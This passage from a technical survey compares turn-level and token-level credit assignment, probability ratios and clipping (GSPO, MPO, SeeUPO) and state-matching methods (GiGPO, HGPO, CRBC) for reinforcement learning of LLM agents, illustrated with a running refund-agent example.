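One reason may be that Li and colleagues report average reward, while Chen and colleagues count only perfect purchases and give no reward for anything less in training. The choice of measure can change the ranking. In the ablation, the token-only advantage with both outputs trained had a higher average WebShop score than VETTA's combination (84.9 against 83.6) but fewer complete successes.

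Tuning may be another. Each team ran the competing method as a baseline. Li and colleagues warn that even slight changes to either of PPO's learning rates can make training fail, so a baseline can easily be poorly tuned. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the token-level methods, unlike Turn-PPO, had an extra cap on the loss from negative advantages.

The number of training runs is a problem for both studies. Li and colleagues give no spread for their average rewards, and gaps of 0.01 to 0.03 on WebShop could easily reverse in another run. Chen and colleagues report three seeds for most of their main results, but these are three tests of one trained model. Their error bars therefore leave out the variation between training runs, which can be much larger in reinforcement learning. This makes the WebShop disagreement weak evidence for either side.

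On Sokoban, turn-level estimates did better in both papers, with both of Li and colleagues' models and under both of Chen and colleagues' rewards. This makes sense because each response ends in a short move, and its wording has little effect on the puzzle. In WebShop, by contrast, a search query contains several words that can each change the results. Chen and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for why a larger α worked better on WebShop, but they did not test it.

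Ma and colleagues provide a better-controlled estimate of the benefit of turn-level credit. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model three times with FACTOR and three times with a baseline that gives all turns the same advantage, using the same seeds and schedule. FACTOR scored higher in all nine comparisons, by an average of 2.2 points in ALFWorld, 2.4 in WebShop and 4.2 in ScienceWorld. Turn-level credit was the most important component, and removing it lowered scores by 2.5 points on average. The method needed 3.5 times as many interactions with the environment because it restarts episodes from intermediate points to improve its value estimates. These gains are much smaller than the 43-point gap between Turn-PPO and token-level PPO in Sokoban, which suggests that such large gaps depend heavily on the task or on how well the baseline works.

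Evidence also supports mixing levels without a critic. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* combines GRPO's episode advantage with a step advantage based on GiGPO's comparison of repeated observations. In ALFWorld, a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 85.9% with episode credit alone, 84.6% with step credit alone and 93.1% with equal shares of each. Varying the shares from step to step raised this to 96.9%. These figures also come from one trained model per setting, tested at its best checkpoint.

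ALFWorld, WebShop, Sokoban and ScienceWorld are small simulations. In these experiments, episodes last at most 50 turns, commands are short, and most of the models have 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. A software agent, by contrast, may write a long program in one turn, and a single advantage for the whole program would give a faulty line the same credit as the correct ones.

Hou and colleagues tested token-level GAE in that setting on a 30-billion-parameter model, with up to 300 turns and a context of 128,000 tokens. The trained model solved 29.8% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 27.0% when trained using GRPO with the same rule for limiting updates, and 23.0% before training. They also report that a critic with one value per step did worse than their token-level critic. The lead over GRPO is 14 problems out of 500, but they also used the method to train the 750-billion-parameter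 GLM-5.2.

Turn-level credit has also helped on longer tasks. *Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) trained search agents that summarise their history and cite the turns that mattered. The method strengthens GRPO's positive advantage for turns cited in successful attempts, especially if similar turns are cited in several successes and no failures. It strengthens the penalty for turns cited only in failures. On BrowseComp-Plus, which requires agents to combine facts from many documents, the method beat the best competing method by 8.5 points with an 8-billion-parameter model and by 5.6 points with a 32-billion-parameter model. The test set had only 83 questions, so these leads amount to about seven and five more correct answers. The method also brought a gain of 4.9 points on GAIA's research questions.

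Neither result shows whether turn-level or token-level credit works better for large agents. Yin and colleagues compared turn-level credit with other methods that have no token-level critic, and Hou and colleagues did not test Turn-PPO. For software agents that write long responses, the available evidence favours a token-level critic if it has learned to predict returns before the policy relies on it. For agents that issue one short command per turn, a turn-level critic is safer to start with because it did better in three of Chen and colleagues' four environments and has far fewer values to learn.

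## Probability ratios and clipping at each level

An advantage is estimated for the policy that generated the episodes. After one update, those episodes come from a slightly outdated policy. Generating an episode can take dozens of model calls, so discarding the batch would be wasteful, and PPO and GRPO can use it for several updates. They correct for the difference between the current and old policies with the ratio of the probabilities that the two give to a token, turn or whole trajectory.

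### Why reuse needs a ratio

Suppose the refund agent issued the refund with probability 0.5 when it collected its episodes, and an update has since raised this to 0.6. Refunds appear in half of the old episodes, which is too few for the new policy. Weighting each refund by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 and each alternative by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 restores the right proportions. In general, for actions sampled from the old policy,

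E_old[ (π_new(a | h) / π_old(a | h)) · A(h, a) ] = E_new[ A(h, a) ]

The advantages still describe the old policy, however, and a few large ratios can dominate the average. PPO therefore clips the ratio. With ratio ρ and threshold ε, it maximises the average of

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

where clip replaces a value outside the range with the nearest limit. If ε is 0.2, an action with a positive advantage stops contributing to the gradient once its ratio exceeds 1.2. An action with a negative advantage stops contributing once its ratio falls below 0.8. If the policy has moved in the wrong direction, clipping leaves the gradient in place, so training can reverse the mistake. Clipping doesn't strictly limit the change in the policy, because updates for other actions use the same parameters and can push a clipped action further.

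### The ratio of a token, a turn and a trajectory

Let ρₜ,ᵢ be the ratio for token i of turn t. A response's probability is the product of its token probabilities, so the ratios multiply too:

ρₜ = Πᵢ ρₜ,ᵢ for a turn

ρ(τ) = Πₜ ρₜ for a trajectory

The environment's probabilities are the same under both policies and cancel from the trajectory ratio. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, introduced a length-normalised version for their method, GSPO. For a sequence of L tokens it is

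s = ρ^(1/L)

which is the geometric mean of the token ratios.

Suppose an update gives every token in the refund agent's 200-token lookup turn a ratio of 1.01, and the lookup has a positive advantage:

| Ratio | Value | Effect of a threshold of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Each token | 1.01 | Clips no token |
| Turn | 1.01²⁰⁰ ≈ 7.3 | Clips the whole turn |
| Turn, normalised | 1.01 | Does not clip the turn |

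If all 1,000 tokens in the episode had this ratio, the trajectory ratio would be about 21,000.

The same threshold therefore sets very different limits. To keep the turn's ratio below 1.2, the average token ratio must stay below about 1.0009, whereas a limit of 1.2 on the normalised ratio would let the whole response become about 7 × 10¹⁵ times as likely as before. Zheng and colleagues use much smaller thresholds for GSPO, 0.0003 below 1 and 0.0004 above it, compared with 0.2 and 0.27 for GRPO. With these settings, GSPO would also clip the lookup turn.

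Token-level and turn-level clipping also respond differently to changes in individual tokens. If one token rises from a probability of 0.5 to 0.65 and the rest stay the same, token-level clipping drops that token and trains on the other 199, while turn-level clipping drops all 200. Changes in opposite directions can cancel in the turn's ratio. If half the tokens have a ratio of 1.3 and half have 1/1.3, the turn's ratio is 1, so turn-level clipping drops nothing, while token-level clipping drops half of the tokens.

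Probability ratios over larger units correct for more of the change in policy. The trajectory ratio corrects for the change over the whole episode. The turn ratio corrects for it over one response, but still relies on histories that the old policy generated. The token ratio corrects for it only at the next token, which follows a partial response that the old policy generated.

The ratio gets noisier as it covers more tokens. Suppose each token's ratio is independently 1.1 or 0.9 with equal probability. The average ratio is 1 at every level, but the standard deviation is 0.1 for a token, 2.5 for a 200-token turn and 145 for a 1,000-token trajectory. Normalising removes most of this noise, but the normalised ratio no longer gives an exact correction.

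### One update per batch

If an algorithm makes exactly one update per batch, the old and new policies are identical when it computes the gradient. Every ratio is 1 and clipping has no effect. The gradients agree as well. For a turn with advantage A,

∇(ρₜ A) = A ρₜ Σᵢ ∇ log π(aₜ,ᵢ | hₜ, aₜ,<ᵢ) = A Σᵢ ∇ log π(aₜ,ᵢ | hₜ, aₜ,<ᵢ)

Token ratios give the same sum, and so does a trajectory ratio if the whole episode has one advantage. Ren and colleagues prove that the turn and token sums agree when both use the same advantages and weights. The normalised ratio adds a factor of 1/L, which matches GRPO when GRPO averages over the tokens of each response.

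*When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports training AppWorld agents this way because computing power was limited, and notes that the clipped objective then reduces to REINFORCE. The level of the ratio also makes no difference in CANOPY, because Pu and colleagues make only one update per batch.

Probability ratios can differ from 1 even when training uses each episode only once. Zheng and colleagues split each batch into four parts and update the policy after each one, so the last three parts come from an older policy than the one being updated. Ratios can also differ from 1 before any update, because the programs that generate text and those that train the model may compute slightly different probabilities for the same token.

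### GSPO and the case for longer units

Zheng and colleagues designed GSPO as a general method for training large language models, because they had found GRPO's token ratios unstable on long responses. They report that it particularly helps mixture-of-experts models, which activate only some of their components, called experts, for each token. In a 30-billion-parameter model, a single update changed about 10% of the experts activated for the same response. Token ratios then fluctuated widely, and GRPO trained properly only when the software reused the original choice of experts, a workaround GSPO didn't need. GSPO also did better than GRPO on maths and programming for the same amount of computation, although it clipped about a hundred times as many tokens.

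The GSPO paper's theoretical argument is that a token ratio cannot correct a distribution from which the algorithm has drawn only one token. The objection is not strong, because averaging over many episodes can correct for the change in policy even with one sample at each position. GSPO's normalised ratio also does not make the exact correction that the argument requires.

Clipping may explain more of the benefit than weighting by the ratio does. On maths problems, *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) compares GSPO-style training with and without the ratio as a weight, keeping sequence-level clipping in both. The reward curves mostly overlapped. *Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences* (2026) raises the concern that GSPO's tight thresholds may also hold back useful updates.

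These experiments used tasks with a single response. *Glasseek* (2026) trains search agents with a method based on GSPO, but averaging over a long episode can hide a large change in one turn. If every token in the refund agent's 100-token reply had a ratio of 1.05 and the episode's other 900 tokens had a ratio of 1, the reply would be about 130 times as likely, yet the normalised ratio for the episode would be only 1.005. *HISPO* (2026) makes a similar criticism of treating a long piece of reasoning as one unit, and adds segments as an intermediate level.

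### Separate levels for credit and ratio

*Stabilizing Off-Policy Training for Long-Horizon LLM Agents via Turn-Level Importance Sampling* (Li, Elmahdy and colleagues, 2026) combines a normalised ratio for each turn with token-level advantages from GAE. The paper proves that the resulting gradient gives every token in a turn the same credit. If a response has three tokens with advantages of 0.4, 0.2 and 0, and clipping removes none of them, each token gets 0.2. This happens even on the first update, when every ratio is 1, because each advantage multiplies the same ratio, and the gradient of that ratio includes every token in the turn.

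GSPO-token, a variant that Zheng and colleagues suggest for tasks with several turns, keeps the credit separate. The software uses the value of the shared ratio but differentiates only the token's own probability. Ren and colleagues do the same in their method, multiscale policy optimization (MPO), where an unclipped token contributes

ρₜ Aₜ,ᵢ ∇ log π(aₜ,ᵢ | hₜ, aₜ,<ᵢ)

The turn then determines the weight and the clipping, while each token keeps its own advantage, so an algorithm can use one level for credit and another for the ratio. MPO depends on this separation because, like VETTA, it uses centred token credit. The centred differences sum to zero within a turn, so they would vanish from the gradient if all tokens shared an ordinary turn ratio.

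Li and colleagues tested turn ratios on search tasks with a 7-billion-parameter model. One run with token ratios collapsed, and before it did, the ratios varied most on tokens that only formatted the output. Turn ratios made the gradient several orders of magnitude smaller, but success still sometimes dropped sharply.

The full method, SO-PPO (called ST-PPO in an earlier version), therefore also divides each update by the size of the gradient that clipping removed, whenever that size exceeds 1. This assumes that a large removed gradient indicates a batch too outdated to trust. With both changes, training stayed stable on two question-answering datasets.

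On medical questions, SO-PPO averaged 53.9%. A variant, SO-GRPO, which uses token ratios and one advantage per episode but rescales its updates the same way, averaged 55.3%. The rescaling may therefore matter more than the level at which the ratio is computed.

### MPO's two bounds

Ren and colleagues support turn ratios with a guarantee about how much an update improves the policy. Let S_turn be the improvement that turn ratios predict from old episodes, given exact advantages. For a task with n turns,

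J(new) − J(old) ≥ S_turn − 2 A_max n(n − 1) α²

Here A_max is the largest absolute value an advantage can take, and α is the largest possible difference, after any history, between the probabilities the two policies assign to the same set of responses. The penalty arises because S_turn uses histories from the old policy. Each turn can shift the distribution of later histories by up to α, and these shifts add up. A task with one turn has no later histories, so its penalty is zero.

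Token ratios give a different prediction, S_token. If responses have at most L tokens, Ren and colleagues show that the two predictions differ by at most

2n A_tok L(L − 1) α_tok²

where A_tok and α_tok are the corresponding limits for single tokens. The lower bound for token ratios subtracts this term as well as the turn-level penalty. The extra term comes from partial responses, since a token ratio judges each new token after words that the old policy wrote.

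For example, suppose a response consists of two words that must match, such as an order and its refund amount. The old policy picks each word at random from two options, so it succeeds 50% of the time. The new policy picks the first option for each word with probability 0.6, so it succeeds with probability 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52. Turn ratios predict this gain of 0.02 exactly, but token ratios predict no gain, because favouring one option for either word doesn't help while the other word remains random. The formula for the extra penalty also gives 0.02, so it is not an overestimate in this case.

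For long responses, the extra penalty from token ratios is much larger than the turn-level penalty. Ren and colleagues compare the bounds under the same limit Δ on how much each response distribution may change, measured by KL divergence and spread evenly over L tokens. With n turns and rewards between 0 and 1, the turn-level penalty is n(n − 1)Δ, and token ratios add n(L − 1)Δ. For the refund task, which has four turns of at most 400 tokens, the turn-level penalty is 12Δ and token ratios add 1,596Δ.

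This comparison does not prove that training with turn ratios produces better agents. A lower bound limits how bad an update can be, and the actual result may be far better. Ren and colleagues say that they compare worst-case penalties, not achieved improvements. S_turn and S_token can also differ, so a larger penalty doesn't always mean a weaker bound. Both bounds assume a limit on policy change that clipping does not enforce. They also describe averages over unlimited episodes, so they leave out sampling noise, the main drawback of long products of ratios.

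### MPO's measurements and results

Ren and colleagues also measured where a critic's predictions change within an episode. They used 2,048 trajectories, containing 16,323 turns, from eight checkpoints of one search agent's training. For each trajectory, they split the variance of the predictions into variance between turn averages and variance within turns. Differences between turns accounted for a median of 89.5% of the variance.

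Only 9.2% of the squared changes in the critic's predictions from one token to the next occurred at boundaries between turns, where tools reply. The rest came from many small changes that accumulate within turns. The measurement covers only one run, and the critic's predictions may differ from the true values. The measurement supports assigning credit by turn, but it is not evidence about the level at which to compute the probability ratio.

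The experiments test the two choices more directly. The table gives success rates in per cent for a 4-billion-parameter model on two search benchmarks and on Automation Bench, which checks the final state after office workflows:

| Method | Credit | Ratio | BrowseComp-Plus | GAIA | Automation Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Episode | Token | 39.3 | 33.9 | 4.3 |
| GSPO | Episode | Sequence, normalised | 38.6 | 34.3 | 5.2 |
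| PPO | Token | Token | 40.9 | 31.7 | 11.7 |
| MPO without token differences | Turn | Turn | 41.8 | 34.2 | Not reported |
| MPO with token ratios | Turn and token | Token | 45.7 | 36.4 | 12.5 |
| MPO | Turn and token | Turn | 48.1 | 39.5 | 13.3 |

The last two rows differ only in the ratio. Turn ratios added 2.4 points on BrowseComp-Plus, 3.1 on GAIA and 0.9 on Automation Bench. With a 30-billion-parameter model, the gains were 2.1, 2.2 and 1.8 points. Credit made a larger difference on the search tasks, where removing the token differences lowered the smaller model's score by more than 5 points on each benchmark. When the whole episode had one advantage, changing from token to sequence ratios made little difference.

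Ren and colleagues trained each setting once and report the best checkpoint, so gaps of 1 or 2 points could be chance. The turn ratio scored higher on every reported measure at both model sizes, which makes a consistent benefit more likely. However, the paper gives neither the clipping threshold nor the number of updates per batch. Both matter when the ratio is a product over the tokens of a long turn, since a threshold of 0.2 would clip a 2,000-token turn after an average change of less than 0.01% in each token's probability.

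### LOOP's preference for tokens

*Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Interactive LLM Agents* reaches the opposite conclusion in AppWorld. Its method, LOOP, compares each attempt's reward with the average reward of the other attempts and gives the whole episode one advantage. The paper defines the ratio per token, per turn and per trajectory. It argues that the per-token version is more stable, and its best method clips per token. *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* also describes LOOP's token-level variants as stronger.

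LOOP and MPO therefore differ on the ratio, but MPO also has a critic, gives different tokens different credit, and was tested on other tasks and models. Token clipping also has a practical advantage in long episodes, because one unusual token doesn't remove everything around it from the update. An experiment to isolate the effect of the ratio would have to keep credit assignment fixed and tune the clipping threshold separately for each level.

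Hu and colleagues also compared GSPO with GRPO on AppWorld, but with a clipping threshold poorly suited to GSPO. GSPO did worse with both of their 14-billion-parameter models, scoring 24.1% against GRPO's 35.5% with one and 32.9% against 40.4% with the other. On the function-calling tasks of BFCL v4, GSPO did better with both. They used a threshold of 0.2 for every method, about 500 times the upper limit that Zheng and colleagues chose for GSPO. GSPO would hardly ever have clipped anything at that threshold, so its collapse on AppWorld with one of the models is weak evidence about sequence-level ratios.

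### SeeUPO and updating the last turn first

Hu and colleagues' own method, SeeUPO, uses turn ratios in a different way. It treats each turn as a separate agent that acts once, and updates the turns in reverse order. After updating the last turn, it multiplies the episode's advantage by that turn's ratio before updating the turn before it:

M₄ = ρ₄ · A, M₃ = ρ₃ · M₄, and so on

Here A is the episode's reward minus the group average. The update to turn 3 uses M₄, so it depends on how the agent now behaves in turn 4.

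The refund task shows why the order of learning could matter. Looking up the customer's order is useful only if the agent acts on the result. As long as the agent issues the refund at turn 3 regardless, the lookup adds nothing to the 70% success rate. Once the agent has learned not to issue a refund at turn 3 when the lookup returns "refunded", the lookup raises success to 94%.

Hu and colleagues turn this reasoning into a proof by backward induction. The last turn becomes optimal for every history, then the turn before it becomes optimal given the last one, and so on to the first. They conclude that the policy converges to the best possible one. The proof needs accurate advantages, bounded rewards and updates that fully solve each turn's optimisation problem. It also makes two assumptions that language agents rarely satisfy:

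- Each turn has its own policy. In practice all turns share one model, so updating turn 1 can undo what turn 4 has learned. Hu and colleagues acknowledge the gap and argue that a large model has enough capacity to behave differently in different turns. Capacity alone doesn't prevent one update from interfering with another.
- The policy depends only on the initial task and the agent's earlier responses. This is harmless if they determine every reply from the environment. In the refund task they don't, and a policy that ignored the tool's reply could succeed at most 70% of the time. Backward induction can handle uncertain replies, but the proof would have to include them in the history and average over them.

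With Qwen3-14B and at most 10 steps per episode, the order of updates had a large effect on success:

| Update order | AppWorld | BFCL v4 |
|---|---|---|
| Last turn first | 63.6% | 58.0% |
| First turn first | 56.1% | 54.3% |
| Random | 33.3% | 51.3% |

Among the standard methods, GRPO scored highest on AppWorld, at 40.4%, and GSPO scored highest on BFCL v4, at 45.8%. SeeUPO took about 1.5 times as long per training step.

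The convergence proof does not reliably predict which versions work well in practice. It covers raw advantages and advantages normalised over the whole batch, which scored 39.9% and 63.6% respectively on AppWorld. Normalising within each group of attempts loses the convergence guarantee but still scored 62.4%.

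## Assigning credit when the state is hidden

An agent that has read "paid" is right to issue the refund 92% of the time. In the other 8% of cases, a refund already exists, so the reward is 0 and training lowers the probability of a sensible decision. These updates do not bias the policy gradient, but hidden state causes errors in some methods that compare actions across episodes or predict values.

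### What hidden state leaves intact

With full-episode returns, the policy gradient estimate is correct on average even if nobody learns the hidden state, because the derivation averages over it. In *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, Baisero and Amato (2021) state the policy gradient theorem with the history in place of the state.

A baseline that ignores the chosen action is just as harmless when it uses the hidden state s. The agent chooses from the history alone, so once the history is fixed, its choice is independent of s:

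E[ b(h, s) ∇ log π(a | h) ] = E[ b(h, s) Σₐ ∇π(a | h) ] = 0

Suppose a partly trained agent that has read "paid" issues the refund with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the order alone. Its chance of success given the history is about 0.75. Given the hidden fact as well, it is 0.8 if no refund exists and 0.2 if one does. The last two columns subtract these baselines from the reward:

| Refund already exists | Action | Reward | Baseline from history | Baseline from history and state |
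|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Issue | 1 | +0.25 | +0.20 |
| No | Leave alone | 0 | −0.75 | −0.80 |
| Yes | Issue | 0 | −0.75 | −0.20 |
| Yes | Leave alone | 1 | +0.25 | +0.80 |

With either baseline, issuing the refund gets an average credit of +0.17 over the hidden cases, and leaving the order alone gets −0.67. Accounting for the hidden refund in the baseline reduces the penalty for an unlucky refund, but it also increases the credit for an agent that left the order alone by luck.

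A single return cannot show whether the agent chose badly. Zhang separates decision errors, where the agent had enough information but chose poorly, from information gaps, where no available action could have supplied the missing fact. Sensible attempts to gather information are a third category, because they can be right even when the episode fails. If the agent issues a duplicate refund after reading "paid" in the cache, that is an information gap, since rereading the cache would not have helped. According to Zhang, most credit assignment methods do not make these distinctions.

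### When a comparison identifies credit

Zhang's survey sets out two propositions about when data can reveal an action's effect. The effect is defined as a difference in return:

Δ = E[ R(a) − R(a′) | same state before the action ]

Here a is the action taken and a′ is a reference action. The definition also fixes what happens after the action, including the policy that finishes the episode, the time limit, the grader and the treatment of random events. Changing any of these changes the quantity being measured.

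The first proposition is that restoring the same state and trying both actions identifies Δ. If both branches then follow the same rules, the average difference in their returns is an unbiased estimate of Δ. Using the same random numbers in both branches can reduce the estimate's noise without changing its expected value.

For the refund agent, one would save the full state just after "paid" appears, then issue the refund in one copy and leave the order alone in the other. Issuing the refund changes the reward by +1 if no refund exists and by −1 if one does. That difference is correct for each saved order, but the agent has to choose without knowing whether a refund exists. The useful figure for its policy is therefore the average difference, weighted by how often the agent will meet each case, which is 0.921 − 0.079 = 0.842.

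The second proposition is that logged text, actions and rewards may not reveal even the sign of Δ. Zhang proves it with a hidden coin:

- The coin is fair and shows 0 or 1.
- The text before the decision is always the same, so it gives no information about the coin.
- The logged action always equals the coin.
- The logged reward is always 1.

The log therefore contains each action half the time, always with a reward of 1. It never shows what the other action would have earned. Two different worlds fit it equally well:

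| Coin | Logged action | Logged reward | Reward for the other action, world A | Reward for the other action, world B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In world A, action 1 always succeeds and action 0 succeeds half the time, so choosing 1 over 0 is worth +½. In world B it is worth −½. It is impossible to determine from the log alone which world produced it.

The third premise makes this possible. A language model that chose its actions using only the constant text would have no information about the coin, so it could not match its actions to it. Each action would then be taken under both outcomes of the coin, and the average rewards would show which action was better. The proposition applies when whoever acted knew something that the log leaves out.

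That happens easily with demonstrations. Suppose a clerk who can see the payment database handles orders that show "paid", and issues a refund only when one doesn't already exist. In the log, the clerk issues a refund in 92% of cases and doesn't in the other 8%, and every case succeeds. Comparing average rewards suggests that the choice makes no difference, but for an agent that sees only "paid", issuing the refund is worth 0.842 more than not issuing it.

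Zhang gives two conditions under which logs are enough. Given the recorded information, the choice of action must be independent of the reward each action would have earned, and both actions must have some chance of occurring. An agent's own rollouts meet the first condition if the record contains the full context for each call. Zhang concludes that partial observability is a failure of identification, not just a source of noise. This is true of the clerk's log but too strong for these rollouts, where a hidden refund only adds noise.

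### Text, decoder state and environment snapshots

Restoring "the same state" can mean several things, and Zhang asks researchers to report which one they used:

| Operation | What it restores | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Re-feeding the text | The tokens in the model's context | Rounding in the model's calculations, and the environment |
| Resuming the decoder | The model's stored calculations for those tokens, and its random-number state if saved | The environment |
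| Restoring a snapshot | Databases, files, caches and running programs, as far as the snapshot covers them | The model's calculations, and outside services |

For an agent, the environment usually matters most. Giving the model the text up to "paid" again does not undo a refund that another branch has issued, so each branch needs its own copy of the saved environment.

The gap between re-feeding text and resuming the decoder is smaller but measurable. In *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying*, Matteson (2026) used school-level maths problems, which involve no outside environment. He chose tokens where the model's two leading options had similar probabilities, completed the solution several times with each option, and took the difference in success rate as the token's credit. He estimated this credit twice from the saved decoder state and once from re-fed text.

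In the main test, with four completions per option, re-feeding changed the sign of the estimate or moved it to or from zero in 33.8% of cases. Repeating the test from the saved state did so in 15.1%. Both figures exclude tokens whose credit was zero in every run. Most changes were to or from zero, and only 3.9% of the estimates from re-fed text switched between positive and negative.

The cause is rounding, which makes a sum depend slightly on the order in which the computer adds the numbers. That order depends on which requests the computer processes together and how it divides up the text. When Matteson switched to software that fixes the order, all three runs agreed exactly. The errors averaged about zero, so re-feeding is adequate for an average over many tokens but is a poor way to pick out individual "critical" tokens from a few completions.

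### GiGPO and repeated states

Saving and restoring an environment at every turn is expensive. Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, avoid it by looking for states that several attempts happen to visit. Their method, GiGPO, runs a group of attempts from the same initial state and collects every action taken at each repeated state, called an anchor state. The step advantage is

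A_step = (Rₜ − average return in the anchor group) / F

where Rₜ is the discounted return from that step onward. F is either the standard deviation of the group's returns or 1. GiGPO adds this to GRPO's advantage for the whole episode.

In a WebShop example, one attempt opens the wrong product from a results page, goes back, opens the right one and succeeds. Another attempt clicks "Next page" from the same results and fails. GiGPO ranks the right product first, the wrong product second because discounting lowers its return, and "Next page" last.

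With groups of eight attempts, Feng and colleagues report these success rates, averaged over three seeds:

| Model | Benchmark | GRPO | GiGPO, F = standard deviation | GiGPO, F = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | ALFWorld | 72.8% | 86.7% | 86.1% |
| 1.5 billion parameters | WebShop | 56.8% | 65.0% | 67.4% |
| 7 billion parameters | ALFWorld | 77.6% | 90.8% | 90.2% |
| 7 billion parameters | WebShop | 66.1% | 72.8% | 75.2% |

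GiGPO's extra calculation took about half a second of a six-minute training step. More than 65% of the states in ALFWorld recurred, so most steps could be compared with others taken from the same state. If no state recurs, GiGPO reduces to GRPO.

The size of the gain depends on the baseline. In *Cross-Rollout Bellman Closure for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Ren, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained the smaller model on WebShop again and got 71.1% with GRPO and 75.8% with GiGPO. GiGPO still scored higher, but only by 4.7 points.

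### When matching text hides a difference

GiGPO needs a rule for deciding when two states are the same, as *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents* (2026) points out. In practice the rule usually compares what the agent can see. Suppose the refund agent has an extra turn before it acts, in which it opens a refund form that looks the same for every order. After "paid" it issues the refund 90% of the time, and after "refunded" it always leaves the order alone. If 1,000 attempts start from freshly drawn states, matching on the form's text puts all of them in one group with an average return of 0.876:

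| Earlier reading and action | Attempts | Success | True advantage | Return minus group average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Paid", issue | 684 | 92.1% | +0.08 | +0.05 |
| "Paid", leave alone | 76 | 7.9% | −0.76 | −0.80 |
| "Refunded", leave alone | 240 | 100% | 0 | +0.12 |

The group mixes orders with and without an existing refund, and it also mixes agents that know different things. Its average is too high for attempts in which the agent read "paid" and too low for those in which it read "refunded".

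*Hierarchy-of-Groups Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (He, Feng and colleagues, 2026) identifies this mixing of histories as a serious source of bias in GiGPO's advantages, though its effect on the policy gradient is milder. After "paid", both actions' advantages are too low by the same 0.04, so the error acts like a poorly chosen baseline. With F = 1 and one visit per attempt, it adds noise but does not change the direction of the expected gradient. That direction is less well preserved when advantages are divided by the standard deviation or several visits from one attempt are counted.

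HGPO, a method from He and colleagues, forms nested groups of steps. The widest group contains every step with the same current state, and narrower ones also require the preceding one, two or more states to match. The final advantage is a weighted average across the groups, with more weight on longer matches. In the refund case, matching one earlier state separates "paid" from "refunded". Requiring the whole context to match would give a cleaner comparison, but He and colleagues found that such steps were rare and their groups small, which makes the estimates noisy.

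The HGPO paper proves that the combined estimate lies between the extremes in bias and variance. The proof assumes that longer matches have less bias, and it adds the variances as though the groups' estimates were uncorrelated, although nested groups share many steps. HGPO compares earlier states but not earlier actions, so it can still group attempts that took different actions but saw the same pages.

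Shared starting snapshots remove much of the problem. If all eight attempts start with the same database and cache, they get the same reading, and "paid" and "refunded" never meet in one group. This works when every relevant hidden fact is fixed before the episode and the environment then responds deterministically. It does not cover differences that arise later:

- A refund command times out and takes effect in only some of the attempts.
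- A simulated customer gives different answers in different attempts.
- Two attempts reach the same page with different numbers of turns left.

Training also needs many snapshots in realistic proportions. Of every 76 snapshots that show "paid", six contain a hidden refund, and in those six the group comparison correctly favours leaving the order alone. The policy cannot distinguish these six from the other 70, so a training set with too many hidden refunds would teach it to withhold refunds that customers are owed.

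Looser matching can instead group observations that require different actions. *STAPO* (2026) requires exact matches for structured observations but groups free text by similarity. Two order pages that differ only in the words "paid" and "refunded" could be very similar as text but require opposite actions.

### Linking states across attempts

GiGPO scores each visit to a state by what happened later in the same attempt. Newer methods also use the outcomes of other attempts that passed through the same later states. Suppose one attempt goes from page A to page X and succeeds, while another goes from page B to page X and fails. GiGPO credits the step from A with a success and the step from B with a failure. If X is really the same state in both attempts, the difference arose after X, and both steps should get the same credit.

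GraphGPO, an earlier method that Ren and colleagues use as a baseline, merges attempts into a graph and values each state by its shortest observed path to success. One lucky success can therefore give a state a high value even if most attempts from it failed.

Ren and colleagues' method, CRBC, uses the observed frequencies instead. It gives success a value of 1 and failure a value of 0, and solves this equation for every other state at once:

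V(s) = β Σₐ μ(a | s) Σₓ P(x | s, a) V(x)

Here μ is how often the group took each action, P is how often each action led to state x, and β = 0.98 is the discount. X gets a value of 0.49, and A and B both get 0.48. The credit for an action is its value minus the value of the state. CRBC then divides this credit by the spread at that state and adds the result to the episode advantage.

With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, CRBC completed 96.1% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 89.3% for GiGPO in the same study. A version with the same states and weights that did not pass values between attempts reached 93.0%, so passing values accounts for about 3 points. On WebShop, CRBC reached 81.5%.

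Linking depends more on correct matching than GiGPO does, because every occurrence of an action at a matched state gets the same credit. It can also fail to credit an action for the information it provides, even with a shared snapshot. For example, eight attempts might handle an order that already has a refund, with a cache that shows the refund. Four read "refunded", open the form, leave the order unchanged and succeed. The other four garble the command to read the order, open the same form, issue a refund and fail.

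GiGPO gives the successful reading more credit than the garbled command, because their returns were 1 and 0 respectively. In CRBC both actions lead to the same form, whose value is an average over all eight attempts, so reading the order gets no step credit. Only the episode advantage still favours it. Matching on the environment's true state would not help, because reading the order changed only what the agent knew.

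Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Gated-BEPO*, calculate similar values but apply GAE along each original attempt. Later changes in value then count towards the decision to read the order, which restores part of its credit. The method uses step credit only at states with at least two different observed successors, and uses the episode advantage elsewhere. This rule cannot separate choice from luck, because the same command can lead to two successors when the environment replies differently. CRBC instead requires at least two different actions.

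Over three training seeds, Gated-BEPO's success rates with the smaller model were 93.2% on ALFWorld and 74.0% on WebShop, compared with 90.5% and 70.5% for HGPO. Yan et al. and Ren et al. did not test each other's methods, and a direct comparison is unreliable because their baseline results differ.

### Critics that see hidden information

A learned critic needs no matching rule. The critic in VETTA takes only the agent's context as input, and Chen and colleagues report that VETTA had higher success than GiGPO on all four of their benchmarks. After "paid", such a critic should learn to predict the average return over orders with and without a hidden refund. That average is the value of the history, which is the value used in the policy gradient.

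Training often takes place in a simulator that contains information the agent can't observe, so a critic can also receive the hidden state. The agent does not need the critic after training. MaxIM's critic, for example, had access to the answers while the agent learned to write summaries.

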